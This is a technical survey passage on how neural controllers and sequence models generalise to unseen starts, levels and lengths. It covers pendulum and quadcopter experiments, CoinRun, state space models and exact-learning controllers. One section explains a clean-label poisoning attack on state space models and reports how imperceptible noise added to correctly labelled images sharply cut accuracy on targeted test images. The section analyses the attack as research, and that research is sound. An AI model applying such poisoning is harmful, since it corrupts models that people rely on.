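Razin and colleagues found in pendulum and quadcopter experiments that neural controllers mostly handled starting states lower than those used in training, which fits the account of exploration from the linear case. But these experiments are small, and game-playing agents trained by deep reinforcement learning often do badly on levels they have not seen.

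### A pendulum and a quadcopter

The pendulum's state is its angle $\theta$, which is 0 when it hangs straight down and $\pi$ when it is upright, and its angular velocity $\dot\theta$. At each step of 0.05 seconds, the controller applies a torque $u$:

$$\theta_{h+1} = \theta_h + 0.05\,\dot\theta_h, \qquad \dot\theta_{h+1} = \dot\theta_h + 0.05\,(u_h - 10 \sin\theta_h)$$

Razin and colleagues trained a four-layer ReLU network controller, 50 units wide, by plain gradient descent on two starting states, both at rest, half a radian to either side of upright. The cost was the squared distance from standing upright at rest, averaged over 100 steps. They tested the controller from five lower positions: straight down, and 45 and 90 degrees from straight down on each side. All five runs ended within about 0.04 radians of upright.

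The training cost did not guarantee success on the test starts. Razin and colleagues trained a comparison controller with an extra term in the objective that made hanging down the target for the five test starts. That controller balanced the pendulum from both training starts but left it hanging from all five test starts. Both kinds of controller fit the training starts, so success on the test starts depended on which kind ordinary training reached.

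A plausible reason is exploration of the same kind as in the linear systems. An untrained network outputs torques close to zero, so the pendulum falls in early training. With no torque, it passes its lowest point within the first 20 of the 100 steps. The gradient therefore includes the effects of torques at low positions, although no training run starts there.

However, the training states only loosely match the test starts. A pendulum in free fall passes the horizontal position at more than 4 radians per second, while the test run starts there at rest. Slower states may appear later in training, but the network probably still has to generalise from some speeds to others.

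The quadcopter's state has twelve numbers, for its position, its tilt and the rates at which these change. The controller sets the speeds of four motors and should make the quadcopter hover at a height of one metre. Each run lasts 50 steps, or one second. The network is the same size as before. Razin and colleagues trained it with Adam, so this experiment isn't a test of plain gradient descent. The seven starting states used in training had heights from 0.75 to 1.25 metres. A network output of zero runs each motor at half its top speed, which provides about 56% of the thrust needed to hover, so a quadcopter with an untrained controller also falls.

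Razin and colleagues describe the extrapolation to lower starts as near-perfect, but the final states they list are more mixed. The table summarises these states for three experiments, with five unseen starts per row. The two middle rows come from the same experiment.

| Unseen starts | Median distance from target (m) | Largest distance (m) | Median final speed (m/s) | Highest final speed (m/s) |
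|---|---|---|---|---|
| Height 0.5 m | 0.04 | 0.53 | 0.10 | 3.19 |
| Height 0.5 m, second experiment | 0.16 | 0.56 | 0.80 | 1.58 |
| Height 0.25 m, second experiment | 0.34 | 0.57 | 2.96 | 3.21 |
| Height 0.5 m, up to 1.25 m to one side | 0.13 | 0.19 | 2.02 | 3.55 |

In the first experiment, four of the five runs ended close to the target. In the fifth, the quadcopter ended half a metre too low, tilted by about 40 degrees and falling at 3.2 metres per second. The score behind the near-perfect description can be good despite such a failure, because it averages over the starts, weights errors in tilt and speed a hundredth as much as errors in position, and compares the result with a controller trained to fly to the ground. The scores are not comparable with the error ratios for linear controllers, because this comparison controller steers the wrong way, while the linear baseline does nothing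 in unseen directions.

Extrapolation weakened with distance. In every run that started at a height of 0.25 metres, the quadcopter was moving at more than 1.5 metres per second at the end. Razin and colleagues still count this as substantial extrapolation, because the comparison controller ended near the ground from the same starting points.

Success from lower starts doesn't imply success everywhere, because a falling quadcopter explores only lower heights. All the unseen starts were level and at rest, and none was higher than the training starts. Starting upside down or spinning could be much harder.

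The sideways experiment also shows that falling can't be the whole explanation. Four of its training starts were half a metre from the central axis, and its test starts were up to 1.25 metres away. Falling does not take the quadcopter to those positions, yet the controller brought it close to the target from all of them, though often at high speed. Razin and colleagues conclude that nonlinear systems need a quantitative measure of exploration. The tendency of ReLU networks to extrapolate linearly could also explain the result. A start one metre to the side lies in the same direction as a training start at half a metre, so the network may apply the same correction more strongly. An experiment on a nonlinear system that does not drift into new states would help separate the two explanations.

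Other neural controllers have handled moderately unfamiliar starting states. *Learning Neural Network Safe Tracking Controllers from Backward Reachable Sets* (2025) enlarged the set of starting states by 10% to 50% and found that neural controllers still performed well. From one start outside the original set, an optimisation-based controller failed to find a valid action. The controller in *Co-state Neural Network for Real-time Nonlinear Optimal Control with Input Constraints* (2025) reached its target from unseen starting values of 20 and −10, but how closely its actions matched the optimal ones depended on the side it started from and on an extra continuity term in its training loss.

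### How training the weights changes the path

In a neural controller, gradient descent changes the weights, and the controller's response to the state changes only as a result. Rodriguez-Gil and Uribe worked out the effect exactly for an LQR problem whose state is a single number, with $x_{t+1} = a x_t + b u_t$ and a penalty on actions. Their controller adds $m$ ReLU units to a fixed gain $K_0$ that already keeps the system stable:

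$$u = K_0 x + \sum_{j=1}^{m} v_j \max(0,\, w_j x)$$

Only the units whose $w_j$ has the same sign as $x$ respond, and each adds $w_j v_j$ to the gain. A network of any width therefore has just two gains, $K_1$ for positive states and $K_2$ for negative ones.

Let $g_1$ be the derivative of the cost with respect to $K_1$. For a unit that contributes to $K_1$, a gradient step of size $\eta$ changes $w_j$ by $-\eta v_j g_1$ and $v_j$ by $-\eta w_j g_1$. Their product becomes

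$$w_j v_j - \eta g_1 (w_j^2 + v_j^2) + \eta^2 g_1^2\, w_j v_j$$

The last term is small when the step is small. Summed over the units, the middle term changes $K_1$ by about $-\eta G_1 g_1$, where $G_1$ is the sum of $w_j^2 + v_j^2$. Gradient descent on the gain itself would change it by $-\eta g_1$. The factor $G_1$, called a preconditioner, rescales the gradient, and $K_2$ has its own factor $G_2$. A further correction is needed when some $w_j$ crosses zero, because that unit then contributes to the other gain. In the 500-unit network run that Rodriguez-Gil and Uribe examined, this happened only at the first step.

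The preconditioner depends on the weights, so two networks that compute the same function can learn at different speeds. A unit with $w = v = 1$ and a unit with $w = 4$ and $v = 0.25$ both add 1 to the gain. But $w^2 + v^2$ is 2 for the first unit and about 16 for the second, so the same gradient changes the second unit's contribution to the gain about eight times as much.

It can also change the direction of learning. Suppose both derivatives are 1. Gradient descent on the gains lowers $K_1$ and $K_2$ equally, but with $G_1 = 2$ and $G_2 = 8$, training the weights lowers $K_2$ four times as fast as $K_1$. With small steps the cost still falls, because each gain moves in a direction that reduces it, but the gains follow a different path.

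Rodriguez-Gil and Uribe's convergence theorem also guarantees that the controller stays stable throughout training. The probability of failure shrinks exponentially with the width of the network, while the permitted step size does not depend on the width. In their simulations, the neural controllers reduced the cost faster than gradient descent on the gains with the same step size. The initial preconditioners were about 5, so a larger effective step probably explains much of this advantage.

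The theorem covers convergence but not behavior on unseen states. The problem has only one optimal controller, and the training starts lie on both sides of zero, so every path in the theorem ends at that controller. If all the starts were instead positive and $a + bK_1$ stayed positive, the state would never change sign. $K_2$ would then have no effect on the training cost and would keep its initial value unless a unit crossed over. If the controller overshot zero during training, the state would become negative and training would start to change $K_2$, so here too the exploration would come from the controller's mistake.

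The path matters more in the earlier system that swaps two axes, which has many optimal controllers. Training with a horizon of 2 and infinitely small steps gave an error ratio of 0.57 there. A fixed preconditioner that doubled the rate of learning for the unseen axis would lower the ratio to 0.28, and one that halved that rate would raise it to 0.77. The training cost would reach the same minimum in all three cases. A real network's preconditioner changes during training, so its effect on unseen states is harder to predict.

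### Unseen levels in CoinRun

Game-playing agents usually learn from images, and they estimate gradients from samples instead of calculating them exactly. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues, 2019) introduced the video game CoinRun to measure how well such agents handle new levels. The agent controls a character that starts at the far left of a level and earns a fixed reward for reaching a coin at the far right. The level also ends if the character touches an obstacle or 1,000 time steps pass. A program generates each level from a random seed, so training and test levels can come from the same distribution without overlapping. Because the coin is always at the far right, scores on these levels don't show whether an agent has learned to seek the coin or to run right.

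Cobbe and colleagues trained agents with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a policy gradient method that limits how much each update changes the policy. They compared a three-layer image network with a deeper one called IMPALA. The table gives the percentage of levels the agents solved after 256 million steps.

| Training levels | Three-layer, training | Three-layer, new levels | IMPALA, training | IMPALA, new levels |
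|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.5 | 66.8 | 99.4 | 66.6 |
| 500 | 97.9 | 70.5 | 99.2 | 80.3 |
| 4,000 | 90.2 | 78.4 | 97.7 | 95.9 |
| 16,000 | 89.2 | 87.6 | 98.0 | 97.8 |
| Unlimited | 90.9 | 90.0 | 98.1 | 98.3 |

With 100 levels, both networks solved nearly every training level but only two-thirds of the new ones. Training on more levels closed most of this gap. With 500 levels, the networks performed almost equally well on the training levels but differed by ten points on new ones. The training method and the number of levels were the same, so this difference probably comes from the inductive bias of the architecture. With unlimited levels, the three-layer network solved only about 90% even in training, which suggests a limit in capacity or optimisation.

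With 500 training levels, replacing some of the agent's actions with random ones also improved performance on new levels, and by more than weight decay, dropout, batch normalisation or altered images did. Rewarding a more random policy had a similar effect. Random actions may help partly because they take the agent to states it would otherwise avoid. Generalising to new levels took far more data in a maze game than in CoinRun. Agents trained on 1,000 mazes solved 92% of those but 68% of new ones, and with 32,000 mazes the gap was still more than five percentage points.

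### Bias, data or optimisation?

A small gap between training and test levels can mean that the agent has learned little. Keshari (2026), in *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?*, trained PPO agents on 200 levels of each of eight Procgen games and compared them with random play on the same levels. After 8 million steps, the CoinRun agents had a gap of only 0.02 points of reward. Their main problem was weak training, since their reward on new levels was 5.72, which is above random play (3.28) but well below published results for the same amount of training.

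The opposite happened in the game Heist, which gives a reward of 10 for completing a level and nothing otherwise. Agents trained for 25 million steps averaged 6.94 on their training levels, about twice as much as random play. On new levels they averaged 3.00, compared with 3.15 for random play. Longer training, which here also used larger batches, improved performance only on the levels the agents had seen.

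Poor training results are weak evidence about implicit bias, because the agent has not yet fitted its training levels. PPO alternates between collecting a batch of runs and taking many gradient steps on it. Beukman, Khetarpal and colleagues found that learning can stall when each round changes the policy too much for the amount of data collected (*Preventing Learning Stagnation in PPO by Scaling to 1 Million Parallel Environments*, 2026). The policy then jumps around a good solution without settling, as gradient descent does when its step size is too large.

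To test this, they took policies that had stopped improving and strengthened the penalty for moving away from earlier policies, and learning resumed immediately. When they weakened the penalty for a better policy, its performance fell. Running more parallel environments also helped, because it provides more data for each round. With over a million environments, agents in a physics benchmark kept improving for a trillion steps, whereas agents with standard settings stalled before ten billion. An agent stuck at such a plateau could fail on new levels even if the bias of its training algorithm were ideal.

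Failures caused by the data are harder to separate from failures caused by the bias. Weltevrede, Horsch and colleagues (2024), in *Training on Irrelevant States Implies Data Augmentation*, give the example of an agent that must reach the centre of a cross. Each of its four training tasks has its own starting arm and background colour. If the agent always takes the shortest route, its position and the background colour each predict the correct move perfectly. The data therefore don't determine whether it learns a rule based on position or one based on colour, such as moving right whenever the background is red. Only the position rule works on a white background.

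If the agent first wanders to the other arms, it sees a red background in places where the correct move is left, up or down. Colour then stops predicting the move, so the choice no longer depends on the learner's bias. Weltevrede and colleagues turned this idea into Explore-Go, a method that starts each training episode with a period of pure exploration. Explore-Go improved performance on new tasks in several benchmarks. The extra states helped even though the agent didn't need them to solve its training tasks.

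### Uncertainty about the environment

The behaviour that performs perfectly in training may be the wrong kind for a new level. *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* (Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with a robot zookeeper that must find the otters. The robot can look through the enclosure windows, which works 95% of the time in any zoo, or read a hand-drawn map. It can learn to read every map in the training zoos perfectly, so training favours the map. But if it reads fewer than 95% of new maps correctly, it would do better in new zoos by looking through the windows.

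Their general argument is that a limited set of training levels is compatible with many possible environments. Let $P(M \mid D)$ be the probability of environment $M$ given the training data $D$, and let $J_M(\pi)$ be the expected reward of policy $\pi$ in that environment. If the prior probabilities are right, the expected reward at test time is

$$J_{\text{test}}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{M \sim P(M \mid D)}\left[ J_M(\pi) \right]$$

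The agent must therefore act without knowing which environment it is in, even if it observes the full state. Ghosh and colleagues call this problem an epistemic POMDP, a partially observed decision problem in which the environment's identity is hidden. They prove that a policy that is optimal in one possible environment can do arbitrarily worse on average than the best policy for the whole mixture. That best policy may even choose actions that are not optimal in any single environment, because they are safe in all of them.

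A guessing game demonstrated the problem. An agent sees a picture of a piece of clothing and guesses its category until it is right, with a penalty of 1 for each wrong guess. The trained agent always gave the same answer for the same picture, so if its first guess was wrong, it repeated the mistake indefinitely.

Suppose the evidence leaves a 60% chance that a picture shows a shirt and a 40% chance that it shows a coat. With a penalty of 1 per wrong guess and a discount factor of 0.99, guessing wrong forever gives a total penalty of 100, so always guessing "shirt" gives an average penalty of 40. Guessing "shirt" and then "coat" reduces the average to 0.4. An agent with no memory of its guesses does best by choosing at random, with probabilities proportional to the square roots of 0.6 and 0.4. It then guesses "shirt" about 55% of the time and has an average penalty of about 1.

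This example is partly a failure of bias. Ghosh and colleagues compared the trained agent with one that guesses randomly after a mistake and one that works through the categories by elimination. All three did equally well in training, so the training objective did not determine what to do after a wrong guess. The zookeeper's problem is different, because always looking through the windows scores worse in training than reading the map. A robot that looked through the windows only when a map was unfamiliar would do as well in training as one that always read the map, but training would not reward it for learning to do so.

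Keshari's results include a possible case of the same problem. In the game Miner, agents that sampled actions from their learned probabilities scored 5.93 on new levels. The same agents scored 0.60 when they always took the most probable action, below the 1.17 of random play. Keshari suggests that, without randomness, the agents may have kept repeating actions that failed, but does not isolate the cause. In another game, FruitBot, always taking the most probable action worked better. Ghosh and colleagues also prove that adding randomness without regard to the agent's uncertainty can fail badly.

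Their method, LEEP, trains four policies on overlapping random samples of the training levels and penalises each for differing from a combination of all four. With 200 training levels, LEEP scored higher than PPO on new levels of three Procgen games, including Heist, and about the same on a fourth. With only 50 levels of a maze game, PPO's performance on new mazes fell during training to below that of the untrained policy, while LEEP's did not. The Heist result suggests that 200 levels of the game contain more useful information than PPO extracts from them, so a shortage of data is probably not the only reason Keshari's agents failed there.

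## Does a controller trained on short runs keep working on longer ones?

The linear controllers in the LQR experiments had no memory, since each push depended only on the current state, but many tasks need memory. A robot that sees a sign at the entrance of a corridor must remember it until the junction. If the robot trained only in short corridors, its training data don't show how long the memory should last. Under fairly strict conditions, gradient descent on linear models with memory provably finds a rule that works at any length. When data are scarce, adding one correctly labeled training example can prevent this. But some small controllers trained on numbers of at most three digits have chosen every step correctly when adding 5,000-digit numbers.

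### What short runs leave open

A state space model keeps a hidden state $s$, a list of $d$ numbers, and updates it linearly:

$$s_t = A s_{t-1} + B x_t, \qquad y_t = C s_t$$

Here $x_t$ is the input at step $t$, $y_t$ is the output, and the hidden state starts at zero. Most of the theory treats such models in open loop, where the outputs don't affect later inputs.

The impulse response is the list of outputs that follows a single input of 1 and then zeros. Its terms are $CB$, $CAB$, $CA^2B$ and so on. Because the model is linear, these numbers determine its output on every input sequence:

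$$y_k = \sum_{j=0}^{k-1} CA^jB\; x_{k-j}$$

A run of $k$ steps involves only the first $k$ terms, so training on runs of that length can't determine any later term, however many runs there are.

Suppose the correct rule halves the influence of an input at every step, so its impulse response is 1, 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 and so on. One hidden number is enough for this, with $A = 0.5$. Now train a larger model on runs of three steps. If $A$ is diagonal with entries $a_i$, each term of the impulse response is a weighted sum of powers, $\sum_i p_i a_i^j$, where the weight $p_i$ is $c_i b_i$. Weights of 0.75, 0.375 and $-0.125$ on the entries 0, 1 and $-1$ fit the training data perfectly:

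| Term | Correct rule | Alternative |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.75 + 0.375 − 0.125 = 1 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.375 + 0.125 = 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.375 − 0.125 = 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.125 | 0.375 + 0.125 = 0.5 |
| 5 | 0.0625 | 0.375 − 0.125 = 0.25 |

The alternative alternates between 0.5 and 0.25 forever, while the correct response dies away. In *Learning Low Dimensional State Spaces with Overparameterized Recurrent Neural Nets*, Cohen-Karlik, Menuhin-Gruman and colleagues (2022) proved that, in general, a model with more than $k$ hidden dimensions can match the first $k$ terms exactly and still be wrong by any amount on the next one. If gradient descent gets the later terms right, it does so because of its implicit bias.

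### Why gradient descent can find the right continuation

Cohen-Karlik and colleagues study a "student" model that learns from the outputs of a smaller "teacher" model. They call a model balanced if $B$ and $C$ contain the same numbers. In a balanced model with diagonal $A$, each weight $p_i = c_i b_i$ is a square, so it can't be negative. This alone rules out the alternative in the table, which needs a weight of $-0.125$.

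It also excludes every other wrong continuation in this example. The first term of the response is 1, so the weights add up to 1 and can be treated as probabilities. Let $Z$ be a random number that equals $a_i$ with probability $p_i$. The later terms of the impulse response are then the moments of $Z$, namely $\mathbb{E}[Z]$, $\mathbb{E}[Z^2]$ and so on. A student that fits three terms has $\mathbb{E}[Z] = 0.5$ and $\mathbb{E}[Z^2] = 0.25$, which gives

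$$\text{Var}(Z) = 0.25 - 0.5^2 = 0$$

A random number with zero variance always takes the same value, here 0.5. The fourth term must therefore be $0.5^3 = 0.125$, and all later terms are right too. This holds however many hidden dimensions the student has.

Two terms would not have been enough. Equal weights on 0 and 1 give 1, 0.5 and then 0.5 for every later term. For a teacher with $\hat{d}$ hidden dimensions, the runs must be longer than $2\hat{d}$ steps because, by a known result in statistics, $2n$ moments identify a distribution on at most $n$ values. With $2\hat{d} - 1$ steps or fewer, no guarantee is possible, since two different teachers of that size can agree on every term in the training data.

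The full theorem assumes that the teacher is balanced, that the student starts balanced with a symmetric $A$, and that the student has more than $k$ hidden dimensions, where $k > 2\hat{d}$. It also assumes enough random training sequences for the loss to measure the squared error on each of the first $k$ terms. If gradient flow then reaches zero loss, the student matches the teacher at every length. Gradient flow makes a small but essential contribution by keeping $B$ and $C$ equal. They play symmetric roles in the loss, so if they start equal they receive equal updates.

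Ordinary training starts from small random weights, which aren't balanced. Cohen-Karlik and colleagues show that while the weights are tiny, the difference between $B$ and $C$ shrinks exponentially and their sum grows at the same rate. Once the sum has grown a hundredfold, the difference has shrunk a hundredfold, so the difference relative to the sum is 10,000 times smaller. They prove that the weights become nearly balanced with probability at least 0.75, for students with more than 20 dimensions and vanishingly small starting weights.

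The theorem assumes without proof that training converges to zero loss. Another version allows a small nonzero loss, but to keep the error below $\epsilon$ for $q$ terms, its proof requires a loss of order $\epsilon^{4\hat{d}(q-1)}$. For a one-dimensional teacher, 11 terms and an error of 0.1, this bound is about $10^{-40}$, ignoring constants.

In experiments, training did far better than this bound suggests. With a five-dimensional teacher and a 40-dimensional student, the error on longer runs fell from high to low as $k$ rose past 10. A student trained on ten-step runs followed the teacher for a few steps past the tenth before its output decayed to zero, while one trained on 20-step runs matched the teacher almost perfectly for the whole length tested. The threshold also appeared when the student was trained with Adam from ordinary small weights and the teacher was an unbalanced ten-dimensional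 system that repeated its input after a fixed delay. Training on 18 steps led to errors soon after step 18, and training on 20 removed them almost entirely.

Nonlinear models showed a similar threshold, but at a longer run length. With a ten-dimensional teacher and gated recurrent units (GRUs), a standard kind of recurrent network, students needed runs of about 40 steps instead of 20, and nobody has explained the difference. Larger starting weights also required longer training runs.

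Earlier theory suggested that gradient descent favours short memory, but the moment argument points to a preference for few hidden dimensions instead. If the teacher's response is 1, 1, 1, ... forever, then $\mathbb{E}[Z]$ and $\mathbb{E}[Z^2]$ are both 1, so the variance is again zero and the student's response never decays. The corridor robot could therefore learn from short corridors to remember the sign indefinitely, since that takes one hidden dimension. Remembering it for exactly 50 steps and then forgetting it takes 50 dimensions in a linear model. If the pattern in these experiments holds, the robot would need training runs of about 100 steps to learn that.

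### Correct examples that break extrapolation

The moment argument requires data that fix all of the first $k$ terms. In *The Implicit Bias of Structured State Space Models Can Be Poisoned*, Slutzky, Alexander and colleagues (2024) studied training sets with only a few sequences. They found that gradient descent often still generalises, but that adding certain sequences can ruin generalisation, even though the teacher labels them. Security researchers call this clean-label poisoning.

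Their explanation starts from an equation for how each diagonal entry of $A$ moves under gradient flow on $n$ sequences of length $k$:

$$\frac{da_j}{dt} = b_j c_j \sum_{l=0}^{k-2} \gamma_l\, a_j^{\,l}, \qquad \gamma_l = \frac{2(l+1)}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \delta_i\, x^{(i)}_{k-l-1}$$

Here $\delta_i$ is the correct output minus the model's output on sequence $i$, and $x^{(i)}_m$ is the $m$-th input of that sequence. The constant term, $\gamma_0$, depends on the second-to-last input. The model multiplies that input by $CAB$, which is linear in $a_j$, so its slope doesn't vanish when $a_j$ is near zero. The coefficients of earlier inputs contain higher powers of $a_j$, which are almost flat near zero. The last input's coefficient is $CB$, which doesn't involve $A$.

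When the second-to-last inputs are small, only the higher powers matter, and an entry that starts slightly larger grows faster than the others. The same greedy low-rank learning occurs in matrix factorisation, and it suits a teacher with few dimensions. A large second-to-last input adds a constant to every entry's growth rate, and the larger entry loses its advantage.

In the main theorem's case, the teacher's impulse response is $d$, then 1 forever. The student's $B$ and $C$ are fixed at all ones, so its first term is $d$ and its later terms are $\sum_j a_j$, $\sum_j a_j^2$ and so on, where the $a_j$ are the diagonal entries of $A$. The student generalises only if one $a_j$ is near 1 and the rest are near 0. A small example has eight entries and sequences of seven steps.

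Suppose the only training sequence is a 1 followed by six zeros. The correct output is 1, so training has to make $\sum_j a_j^6$ equal to 1, and the equation becomes

$$\frac{da_j}{dt} = 12\left(1 - \sum_i a_i^6\right) a_j^5$$

An entry twice as large as another grows 32 times as fast. The larger entry reaches 1 while the others have hardly changed, and the student generalises.

Now add a second sequence, which is zero except for a 1 in the second-to-last place. The correct output is again 1, which requires $\sum_j a_j = 1$. The good solution already satisfies this, so the new sequence doesn't contradict it in any way. But the equation is now

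$$\frac{da_j}{dt} = \left(1 - \sum_i a_i\right) + 6\left(1 - \sum_i a_i^6\right) a_j^5$$

If all the entries start near 0.01, the first part is about 0.92 and the second about $6 \times 10^{-10}$. All eight entries rise together until they add up to roughly 1, with each near 0.125. From there, more than one entry can grow while the others turn negative to keep the sum at 1. For instance, two entries of 0.89 and six of $-0.13$ fit both sequences, up to rounding. That model's response two steps after an input is about 1.69 instead of 1. After 12 steps the response is 0.5, and it later decays to zero.

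Slutzky and colleagues prove that, for odd sequence lengths of at least 7 and at least eight hidden dimensions, there are starting points from which training on the first sequence alone generalises well but training on the pair does not, even though both reach zero training loss. The theorem's lower bound on the error after training on the pair is small. It is the smaller of 0.1 and $(1 - 0.6^{1/(k-1)})/(9d)$, which is about 0.001 in this example. Slutzky and colleagues also acknowledge that the set of such starting points may be very small.

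Their experiments show larger effects. The table gives the error averaged over four random seeds, scaled so that a model that always outputs zero scores 1.

| Setting | Without the harmful sequences | With them |
|---|---|---|
| As in the theorem | 0.0013 | 0.050 |
| Many sequences, $B$ and $C$ also trained | 0.19 | 16.6 |
| State space model followed by a nonlinear network | 0.0016 | 0.055 |

An error of 0.05 in the first row may be larger than it looks because of how it is scaled. The teacher's first term in that row is at least 8, and its later terms are all 1. If the error is scaled by the largest term, the unscaled error is at least 0.4 on terms that should equal 1.

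Slutzky and colleagues also attacked an image classifier built from state space layers (the S4 architecture), which reads a picture as a sequence. They added correctly labelled photographs to a training set of 45,000 small ones. The added photographs contained noise too faint for people to notice, concentrated at the end of the sequence. With 500 added photographs, accuracy on ten targeted test images fell from 70% to 10%. With 5,000, accuracy on 20 targeted images fell from 85% to zero. These results show that the attack is practical, but they are weaker evidence for the proposed mechanism, because the noise was optimised against those particular images and, as the researchers note, doesn't have to be at the end to work.

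The attack also implies that no fixed measure of simplicity can fully describe gradient descent's bias. If gradient descent always chose the simplest solution that fits the data under such a measure, adding an example that this solution already fits would only rule out other solutions. The choice couldn't change, but here it does. The volume hypothesis has a similar problem, since extra correct examples eliminate only wrong solutions and should raise the share of good ones. Both ideas could still describe typical runs, because the proof covers only special starting points.

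The harmful sequence does harm in this example because two sequences determine so little about the seven terms. More data would prevent this. If the training sequences determined all seven terms, only the correct solution would remain, by the moment argument, since the student's weights are all positive and the teacher has two dimensions.

### When short examples dominate

When training runs differ in length, the long ones may have little influence on what a controller learns, so including some may not teach it to handle long runs in general. Katzhendler, Yehudai and Vardi (2026) give a reason to think so in *Implicit Bias in State Space Models and Linear Autoregressive Training*, at least for linear models trained as classifiers.

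Suppose a state space model reads a run and chooses left or right according to the sign of its output. On a longer run, the model multiplies the same weights together more times. For a one-step run the output is $CBx_1$, so doubling all the weights makes the output four times as large. For a five-step run whose only nonzero input is the first, the output is $CA^4Bx_1$, and doubling all the weights makes it 64 times as large.

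In classification the weights keep growing, and each example's effect on them shrinks exponentially with its margin. Suppose a short run and a long run both have a margin of 1. If doubling the weights raises the short run's margin to 4 and the long run's to 64, the corresponding factors are $e^{-4}$, about 0.02, and $e^{-64}$, about $10^{-28}$, so the long run practically stops affecting training.

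Length doesn't always determine the growth rate, because the highest-degree terms can cancel. Katzhendler and colleagues give the example $w_1 + (w_2 - w_3)^2$, a polynomial of degree two. If all three weights grow as $t$, the squared part is zero and the value is $t$. They define the effective degree of an example as the power of the weights' overall size at which its margin grows during training, which is 1 in this case.

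Their theorem describes the direction that the weights approach. It satisfies the KKT conditions, the same necessary conditions as in the results on deep networks, for the problem of finding the smallest weights such that

- every example with the lowest effective degree has a margin of at least 1
- every other example has a margin of at least 0

Each margin here includes only the terms that dominate as the weights grow. When extra steps raise the effective degree, the margins of the shortest runs shape the classifier, while longer runs only need to be classified correctly. Including a few long runs in the training set would then rule out solutions that misclassify them, but nothing would favor a wide margin on those runs. The theorem doesn't cover lengths absent from training. It also describes the limit of endless training, which may be far from where training stops in practice.

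The result assumes that the loss goes to zero, the weights settle into a fixed direction, and every example has a whole-number effective degree. Cai and colleagues' earlier condition for non-homogeneous networks was stricter for models of this kind because it forces the effective degree to equal the ordinary degree. Katzhendler and colleagues found a training set with a single example where the ordinary degree is 4 and the effective degree is 1.

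The paper's third assumption can fail too. In one case, the model predicts the next number in a sequence from the last two and feeds its predictions back in for three steps. From certain starting weights, $w_1$ grows in proportion to $w_2^2$, so the size of the weights grows like $w_2^2$ while the margin grows like $w_2^3$. The effective degree would have to be 3/2, and the theorem doesn't apply. The effective degree can also depend on where training starts, so the data alone don't always determine it. In experiments with models that fed back their predictions for one, three or five steps, the assumptions appeared to hold, and the examples with the lowest effective degree ended with the larger normalised margins.

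### From three digits to 5,000

Papazov, D'Angelo and Flammarion (2026), in *Differentiable Exact Learning*, report the most extreme length extrapolation among these studies. Their controllers work on an unlimited grid of symbols. At each step a controller reads the symbol in one cell, writes a symbol there and moves to a neighbouring cell. For each task, the researchers wrote an expert program, such as one for schoolbook addition, and trained controllers to copy its actions. The training traces include what the expert read, wrote and did next, but not its internal state.

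Their main controller resembles a state space model in which the input selects the transition matrix:

$$h_t = A[x_t]\, h_{t-1}$$

Two more sets of matrices score the possible symbols and moves, and the controller takes the highest-scoring ones. For binary addition it has 11 hidden dimensions and 891 parameters.

This design handles long inputs much more easily than an ordinary state space model does. The grid stores the digits, so the hidden state only has to track things like the current carry. A longer number adds more steps but no new kind of local situation. Choosing among a few symbols also rounds off small errors before they reach the grid, which doesn't happen when a robot outputs a continuous force. The remaining danger is that the hidden state drifts over millions of steps.

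Papazov and colleagues tested each controller on ten random pairs of numbers at a given length, and on every pair of numbers made of one repeated digit, such as 111 + 111. The controller read the symbols from the expert's run instead of acting on the grid itself, and had to choose the expert's action at every step. A controller that does so would also complete the sum on its own, as long as rounding errors don't differ between the two ways of running it. The researchers trained nine controllers per task with different learning-rate schedules, and the last column of the table shows how many passed both tests at the maximum length.

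| Task | Training traces | Longest number in training | Maximum length tested | Passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binary addition | 25 | 3 digits | 5,000 digits | 5 of 9 |
| Decimal addition | 250 | 3 digits | 5,000 digits | 5 of 9 |
| Binary multiplication | 100 | 5 digits | 1,000 digits | 3 of 9 |
| Decimal multiplication | 10,000 | 5 digits | 1,000 digits | 2 of 9 |

Adding two 5,000-digit numbers made entirely of 1s takes 50,070,010 steps, and the successful controllers got every step right. In binary addition, all nine controllers passed the random test at 5,000 digits, but four of them failed on repeated digits. Random tests alone would not have revealed these failures.

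Performance on long numbers also fluctuated during training, even though the training traces were the same short ones throughout. One controller handled repeated digits up to length 2,630 after 200,000 updates, only up to 1,062 after 300,000, and up to 5,000 by 400,000. Ordinary recurrent networks and GRUs also reached the maximum lengths on both binary tasks, so the result doesn't depend on this architecture.

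### Controllers that fit every short input and fail

A controller can match the short traces without learning addition. Papazov and colleagues prove this by building one that behaves like the expert on every pair of binary numbers of up to three digits but fails on longer ones. It counts the digits as it scans the first number and stops if it reaches a fourth. It has 14 internal states, compared with the expert's 11. Even a training set with all 196 possible short pairs would fit both equally well. A similar controller for multiplication, with 38 states to the expert's 32, matches the expert up to five digits and stops at the sixth.

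Testing whether training avoids such rules when it could learn them requires controllers large enough to represent them. A second version of the architecture, the softmax version, constrains each column of the matrices to be a probability distribution. Papazov and colleagues trained it on each binary task at two larger sizes, 22 and 33 dimensions for addition and 64 and 96 for multiplication, with three amounts of data per size. All six configurations for each task were large enough to represent the faulty controller, and five of the six passed at the maximum length. The original version also succeeded at addition with 14 and 17 dimensions, which are also enough to represent the faulty rule.

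This is good evidence for a helpful implicit bias, since neither the data nor a lack of capacity can explain the successes. The source of the bias is less clear. The original version starts with transition matrices that leave the hidden state unchanged, whatever symbol the controller reads. The softmax version starts with only a mild preference for staying in the same state. With 22 dimensions, each state keeps about 11% of its weight and passes about 4% to each of the others. The expert also stays in one state while it scans digits, whereas the faulty controller has to change state at every digit. The starting weights may therefore favour the correct rule before gradient descent begins, though probably less in the softmax version. Papazov and colleagues also did not establish what the failed controllers had learned, and there is no reason to assume that they were counting digits.

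The softmax version couldn't fit even small training sets on the decimal tasks, so its extrapolation there is unknown.

### Proofs for extracted controllers, tests for neural ones

Passing a test at 5,000 digits doesn't prove that a controller will work at 5,001. Papazov and colleagues show that no general procedure can take two controllers of this kind and compute a test length that would settle whether they always agree, because it would solve the halting problem. They therefore turned the trained networks into small discrete machines whose rules can all be examined.

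One of the two methods records the hidden states that occur while the controller runs, groups nearby ones, and merges groups until each combination of group and symbol leads to a single next group. The other continues training the softmax version with a penalty that pushes its probabilities towards 0 and 1, then keeps only the most probable transition from each state. Neither method uses the expert's internal states.

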